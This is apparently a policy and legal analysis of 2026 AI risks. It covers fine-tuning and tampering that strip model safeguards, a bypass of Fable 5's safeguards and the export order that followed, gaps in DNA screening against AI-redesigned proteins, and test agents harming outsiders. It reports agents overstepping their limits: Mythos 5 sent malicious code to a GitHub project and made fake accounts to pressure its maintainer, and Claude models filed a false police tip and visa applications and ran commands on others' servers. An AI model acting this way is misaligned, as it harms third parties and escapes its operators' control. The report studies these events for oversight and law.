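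In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied by chance. Of two copies of the Meta model trained on the same data with the same settings, one could fulfill 73 percent of the requests and the other 82 percent. A company that tested its modified model only once might therefore get a misleading result.

The team also had the Meta model write its own answers to the training questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that the damage comes more from unfamiliar content or formatting than from fine-tuning itself. The judge counted some essentially harmless replies as compliance, so the percentages overstate how often the models said something dangerous.

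*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, a model may refuse less often even though its internal activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A firm that runs its own modified model might be able to use that signal to block harmful requests.

Fine-tuning of this kind uses far less compute than the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. Five passes through Fraser and colleagues' 14,624 examples on the larger model, at a generous 300 word fragments per example, take about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10⁷), or 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is less than 1/30,000 of the lowest threshold the Commission uses when a modifier doesn't know the original compute. So a company can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards without becoming a provider that has to check whether it has done so.

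Deliberate attempts to remove safeguards weaken them much more. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They tampered with each model in nine ways, some malicious and some meant to imitate ordinary fine-tuning, and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They excluded results where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that answers everything badly is of little use to a criminal.

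An automated grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to replies that complied and were more specific and convincing. The worst score after tampering was above 0.74 for every model. One standard Meta model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

Hardening helped only a little. One method lowered that model's average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change its average after malicious tampering. Another reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored about 18 percent on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version. Few companies would want to release a model that had lost so much ability.

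Defenses did better against a much weaker attack. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted one defense for this attack, it cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defenses may stop an attacker who has little data or patience.

The scores are an imperfect measure of danger because a convincing answer can be wrong. Most of the models were also small, although a short trial with models of 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusals, so their findings don't show how well a model is protected when its developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. They also deliberately looked for the worst case, so their results don't show how many people would bother to create it. In 2025, Williams and colleagues looked for verifiable harm from modified models and found little.

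*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the technical reports for most leading open models include no tests of modified versions that others could create. It identifies only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release to test the effects.

Attackers may have little need to modify some models. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called the same model's safeguards mixed. They let the model help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American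 models' safeguards did. However, the model was possibly harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though the independent findings on GLM-5.2 make its results more credible. A stricter rule for those who modify models would do little about a model like GLM-5.3.

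### How long a closed model stays ahead

Laws that protect a closed model's weights help only until an open model is just as capable. How long that takes depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

Two recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones seem to conflict. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared the best open model's cybersecurity score with those of earlier closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, and found a lag of six to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) estimated an overall lag of about three months.

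Barry and Raschka compared different open models. Barry used GLM-5.3, the leader in cybersecurity at the time, while Raschka used Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, whose weights became public on November 4. Raschka's index also measures general ability, and a model can catch up in science or mathematics before it catches up at breaking into computers. CAISI found the reverse with GLM-5.2, which was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026.

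Raschka's estimate also depends on the day it is made. Raschka takes an open model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3, because nobody had published a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

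*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag less on those with public questions than on those with private ones. This may be because published questions end up in training data. If that happens more often with open models, public benchmarks understate the lag.

Open-weight models may also lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One network has about 20 computers, and the full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on that network it got only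 as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack defenders who would notice an attack and respond.

Other estimates of general ability fall between those of Barry and Raschka. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, equal to 8 points on its index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Although Mozilla promotes open models, its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

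| Source | What it compares | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | Several | 4 to 6 months |
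| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | Several | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Leading models since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Leading models | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months, or 2 at release |

All of these estimates are measured back from an open model. Measuring forward from a closed model's release helps show what protecting its weights is worth. By Raschka's figures, Anthropic's Fable 5 came out 177 days before December 3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro surpassed its score 29 days before that date. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights on the day of its release would have had a lead of at most 148 days over people who waited for a free download. The lead might have lasted longer in cybersecurity.

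A head start of a few months can be valuable to defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to similar models. Defenders could lose such a head start if someone stole the model's weights.

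That window may be getting shorter. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026. It warns that this doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

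The lag measures only relative ability, and an open model can be dangerous while still well behind. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and produced working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Finding a vulnerability early is therefore of limited use if the fix takes too long to reach users. The experiment covered only one browser and doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

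### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

The screening software that DNA suppliers use mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but their predicted structures changed little. Some of these designs could get past the software. The team also found that updates made the software better at catching them.

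A buyer might still order a gene in short pieces, which are harder to recognize. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four of the updated tools on such pieces in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They took 5,505 sequences, both AI redesigns and the natural proteins they were based on, and cut the DNA for each on a computer into pieces of eight lengths, from 25 to 200 nucleotides. This gave about 700,000 pieces. To check for false alarms, they added another 170,000 pieces from 1,036 harmless sequences.

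The researchers counted a sequence as flagged if a tool flagged at least one of its pieces. They then calculated a score called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which falls if a tool misses threats or raises false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If a tool is tested on 100 sequences of each kind and classifies 90 of each correctly, it scores (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / 10,000, or 0.8. A tool that classifies 75 of each correctly scores 0.5.

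Two of the four tools worked about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides, the minimum length NSTM-6 covers, as on whole sequences. The third missed more threats as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless sequences at every length. Upgraded versions of the third and fourth tools did better. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software makes a considerable difference.

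This result is encouraging, but the test was easier in some ways than real screening would be. Wittmann and colleagues used only redesigns that at least three of the four tools had flagged as whole sequences, so the results don't cover designs that two or more tools had missed. Each tool also received all the pieces of a sequence in a single order, whereas a buyer could divide them among suppliers. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell synthetic DNA or screening software, though they report the tools' failures as well as their successes.

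No one made the redesigned proteins either, so some of the sequences counted as dangerous might not work. A separate laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as substitutes, suggests that current AI tools can't easily change a sequence enough to evade the updated software while keeping the protein functional. Future tools may do this more easily, and one screening tool flagged almost nothing once a piece shared less than about 30 percent of its sequence with the natural protein. Wittmann and colleagues think current design models largely can't produce working proteins that different, but they want developers to start building software that predicts what a sequence does.

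Good software also needs a good process around it. Zakaria and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a fictitious organization without a laboratory ordered DNA fragments from 38 suppliers. Of these, 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Belonging to the industry's screening consortium made almost no difference, since 12 of its 13 members shipped the fragments, as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers.

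The two results are compatible, because a supplier can have software that recognizes a dangerous fragment and still fail to question the customer. The supplier test was closer to real conditions and more strongly supports the government's plan to test suppliers with simulated customers. The test doesn't show that a malicious buyer could have turned the fragments into a working virus.

### Help for people without expertise

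The most direct test of whether a model helps beginners is a randomized trial in which some get a model and the rest have only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 percent of the people with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

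The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The result is reassuring about those models' effect on practical laboratory work, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

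Novices seem to gain more from models when the work is done entirely on a computer. In another trial, by researchers at the company Scale AI, the nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere, novices with models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Growing cells successfully takes practice and equipment as well as knowledge.

Cyberattacks have no comparable laboratory stage, and a model working as an agent can carry out most of an attack itself. AISI's short tasks range from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that normally require more than ten years' experience. At every level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the closed models of four months earlier. The cost is also falling. AISI estimates that a long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with the older closed models, about $46 with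 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

These experiments, however, tested models rather than beginners using them. Specialists chose the targets, set up the software and recognized when an attack had worked. Ament and colleagues' $1,000 figure covers the computing for the Firefox experiment, but not the knowledge needed to design it. A trial that gave novices and experienced hackers the same open model would show how much of that knowledge an attacker still needs.

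## The June 2026 export order against two hosted models

In June 2026 the US government had to judge the danger of a failed safeguard with little evidence of how much the failure would help an attacker. The Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone for 18 days. Lawyers dispute whether there was any export for the department to control, because customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights.

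### From launch to restored access

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

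Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the finding reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive.

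At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for all customers and left its older ones running.

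Anthropic's engineers spent the next two weeks negotiating with officials. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence the department had and whether it had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

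On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He didn't specify what would count as a breach, and the letter gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

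### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

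Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

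Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical details to contradict it. If the tests were sound, the order did not keep anything in the Amazon report from Chinese intelligence, which could have used Kimi instead.

The government still had some reason to worry about more than that report, because Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and one successful bypass might mean there were others. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

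Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's experts apparently thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

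### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comments that normally precede a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that public rules often follow. The letter to Anthropic was far broader than usual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

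The letter cited two provisions. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and a few other countries. This matches the fear Lutnick described, but it doesn't readily explain why the order also cut off Canadians. A defender could answer that a ban limited to the named countries would be easy to evade, since a Chinese officer can open an account in Toronto. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

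The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The four House members asked whether the department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the members say the Act requires.

Under the first provision, the bureau can use an "is informed" letter to require a license for an export that previously needed none, but not to classify a non-export as an export.

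### Whether an answer is an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export partly by place and partly by nationality. Sending an item out of the country is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign, but people on student or work visas do. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats the design as exported to France.

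A deemed export depends on a "release", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not one. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Merely having potential access to technology is not a release either, because that doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets text back, but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

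The bureau had long taken a similar view of cloud services. Its 2009 and 2014 opinions put remote computing outside export control, and Mayer Brown cites another from 2011. All three were still on the bureau's website when the order came out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that current law doesn't cover such use. The bill doesn't prove this, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubtful point, and a vote in one chamber can't change what the 2018 Act means.

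These examples show how much depends on what the foreign user receives:

| Situation | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer on a work visa opens the weights at Anthropic's office | The weights | Probably a deemed export, if weights count as technology |
| An Indian student in Ohio asks the model to correct an essay | A corrected essay | Probably not |
| A lawyer in Toronto asks it to summarize a contract | A summary | Probably not |
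| A user in Moscow obtains instructions for making a controlled missile part | Controlled technical information | Arguably yes, but of the information and not the model |

The first row is the government's easiest case, but it concerns few employees. Even there, it is doubtful that a model is technology in the legal sense, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't identify any item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use.

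Commerce might reply that access to a model is equivalent to a release because a competitor can train an imitation on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Computers run object code, a translation of a program's source code that people mostly can't read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code with a lot of work, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The possibility of laborious extraction is therefore evidently not enough to make something a release.

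The comparison is imperfect because distillation can reproduce a model's abilities, which are what the government cares about. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so it might justify limiting how many answers one customer can buy, but hardly justifies treating the student's essay as an export.

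Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government, which is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer that explains how to use a controlled hacking tool could be information "necessary" for using it, and nobody disputes that the user receives the answer. The developer may then be the exporter, as Just Security's earlier article on model outputs argued.

This argument supports a control on certain answers, but Lutnick's letter named two models. Suppose a model answers 100 million questions a day from foreigners, and one answer in 10 million contains controlled information. Ten answers a day would be exports, and a ban on the model would block them along with 99,999,990 that export law doesn't cover. Rozenshtein explains that the government would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch the ten. The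 two sides' factual disagreement was about whether the filters could be trusted to do that. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model hasn't yet written give only potential access to controlled information.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as widely distributed software, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible. This argument seems weaker than the one about release, because the public could use the model but couldn't obtain a copy.

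BIS's *Part 734* contains a point in the government's favor that has received less attention. It explains that the regulations set out how far the government has used its statutory power, not how far that power extends. The department could therefore argue that the 2018 Act permits more than its rules have so far covered. But Harvard Law Review finds nothing in the Act, either, that makes access an export.

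Other legal routes also had problems. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could have added models with certain technical features to a temporary control list, so every developer would have known whether its models were covered. That would have addressed the secrecy and the focus on one company, but left open whether access to a model is an export. The 2025 control on closed weights was dormant, and it covered transfers of weights, not queries to a hosted model.

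The Treasury Department's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, so sanctions law can cover access more easily than export law can. But the emergency powers under sanctions law don't extend to "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review describes the result as a "checkerboard of authority" in which no regime clearly supports the order.

### The lawsuit

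Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had employees in Canada who could no longer use the model. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It asked the court to cancel the order and, as The Next Web reported, signaled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement.

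The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (July 31, 2026). No court ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would end again before a court could rule, but only if a party keeps pursuing the case. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to comply and negotiate.

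The legal question therefore remains open, and the bureau's November rule on rented chips doesn't settle it. Commerce could still send a similar letter to another developer, who would again have to obey it or risk criminal penalties to test it.

### Export law as a safety law

In June 2026, no American statute gave officials clear power to halt a deployed model because it was unsafe. California could sue Anthropic for breaking the company's own safety framework, but could not order it to withdraw a model. The June 2 executive order set up only a voluntary review and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. In Europe, the AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until August. Just Security observes that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except to send one-off private letters.

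Export law was a poor fit because it sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to what they will do with a model. The order covered a British team defending a hospital but not an American planning to extort one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If it had been able to verify nationality, the American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. Rozenshtein also points out that a control on foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

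The order could also have affected companies that only used the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the restrictions could apply to automated requests from their own software. For example, a Chicago bank that had built Fable 5 into a programming tool might have needed to know every user's nationality.

The order did not cover other models with similar abilities, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. This made its motives hard to judge, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some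 observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made it easier to tell whether the order was motivated by safety or politics.

Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and they exist to control things like a model with both civilian and military uses. If officials believe that foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. On this reading, the order was "the system working as designed".

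The outcome gives that view some support. Within 18 days, the government obtained a stronger filter and a promise of earlier access to new models for testing, and then lifted the restrictions. A new statute would have taken far longer. Waiting for proof is also risky, because an attacker who finds a serious bypass can use it the same day.

The need for speed, however, is a reason to have an emergency power, not to base it on nationality or leave out any right of appeal. It is also unclear how much the order achieved. Sacks's account implies that Anthropic wouldn't have acted without it, but Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years and had its own reasons to fix the bypass. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners on June 26 after the government asked it to (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That could mean that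 a request is enough, or that this request was more effective because a competitor had lost its best products two weeks earlier.

The episode fits poorly with the theory that regulators leave shared problems to each other. Commerce had no duty to act, and its authority was uncertain, but it acted within days. The theory depends on officials getting little credit for stepping in, which may not be true when a large company's chief executive brings a warning to an administration that already distrusts the developer. One case can't show how often that will happen or that the order prevented an attack. The government has not publicly identified an attack.

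The order had an immediate effect because both models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If the company had published Fable 5's weights three days earlier, the order could not have recalled the model.

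## AI agents that acted on other people's systems in 2026

The June order concerned what foreign users might do with a model. In July, models under test acted against outsiders without any user asking them to. Computer-crime law depends largely on a person's intent, and incident-reporting law largely on the amount of damage. In the two best-known cases, no person intended what the model did, and investigators found no serious damage.

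### What the models did

The UK's AISI tested how well seven models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure their full ability. In 10 of 122 attempts, a model acted against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

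In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The actions took place between July 25 and 28. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the test as it ran. AISI also found that some of its instructions were faulty, which led the model to treat the task as impossible by legitimate means. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because the model sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed.

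Anthropic found the second case during a wider search. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic didn't name the organizations, but the Philadelphia police department identified itself as one of them.

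On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

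Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police criticized the delay, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In another case, a model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

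Detection took days in one case and months in the others:

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator found it | When affected parties heard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code sent to a software project | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub before August 4 | None found |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | None reported |
| 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | None processed |
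| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 | Unauthorized access to another organization's system |

The last row lists one of four break-ins that happened during cybersecurity tests an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

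### Who acted in legal terms

A model isn't a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that courts often consult, says that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

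On that view, AISI acted in the software case, since its staff chose the task, ran the model and allowed it internet access. Anthropic supplied the model but didn't run the test. In the police case, Anthropic was both developer and operator.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can apply to companies and government bodies as well as individuals. But an organization generally has a criminal state of mind only through the people who work for it, and no one at AISI or Anthropic is known to have wanted these incidents to happen.

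The law is much clearer when someone tells an agent to break into a hospital's computer systems. A person who deliberately commits a crime through an innocent helper, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the package, is guilty of the crime, and the same is true if the person uses software instead. The legal difficulty is therefore limited to actions that nobody told the agent to take.

### Whether computer-crime law requires intent

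The main offenses in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentional unauthorized access or intentional damage. Two other provisions cover reckless and accidental damage, but only when it results from intentional unauthorized access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 requires the accused to know that the access or other act was unauthorized, although recklessness about the damage can be enough for one of its offenses. Countries that join the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, also agree to criminalize intentional acts.

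If a person had deliberately done the same things in the software case, parts of the conduct would probably have been legal under the US Act. GitHub invites the public to propose changes to open projects. Fake accounts break its terms of service, but in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal judge held that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job websites would not violate the Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. Sending code in the hope of damaging strangers' computers is more serious and could lead to a charge of attempted damage. But an attempt requires intent, so the charge would fail against AISI's staff.

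Anyone may fill out the police tip form, so the model did not break into a system by submitting it. The closest offense is in Pennsylvania's law on false reports, which makes it a crime for people to pretend to give the police information about an offense when they know they have none. An employee who typed the tip could have broken that law. But nobody at Anthropic appears to have known of the tip until September, so nobody had the required knowledge when the model sent it. The visa applications would raise the same problem under the federal law on false statements, which requires a person to act knowingly and willfully.

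In some of Anthropic's less publicized cases, an agent ran commands on someone else's server through a software flaw or reached data that the owner had put behind a fee. These acts look much more like unauthorized access than filling out a public form does. Prosecutors would still have to find a person who intended them.

Treating the model's own reasoning as a kind of intent would not solve this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed AISI's test in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A court that read the model's reasoning as evidence of an honest mistake could easily be misled. The paper reports similar results for models from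 other companies.

An operator who repeated AISI's setup today could no longer claim to be surprised if the agent overstepped. That would help to show recklessness, but the US Act doesn't punish reckless access. American courts can treat "willful blindness" as knowledge, but only if the accused believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 attempts (21 percent), under unusual conditions. That rate would alarm a careful operator, but it hardly makes a break-in on any given run highly probable.

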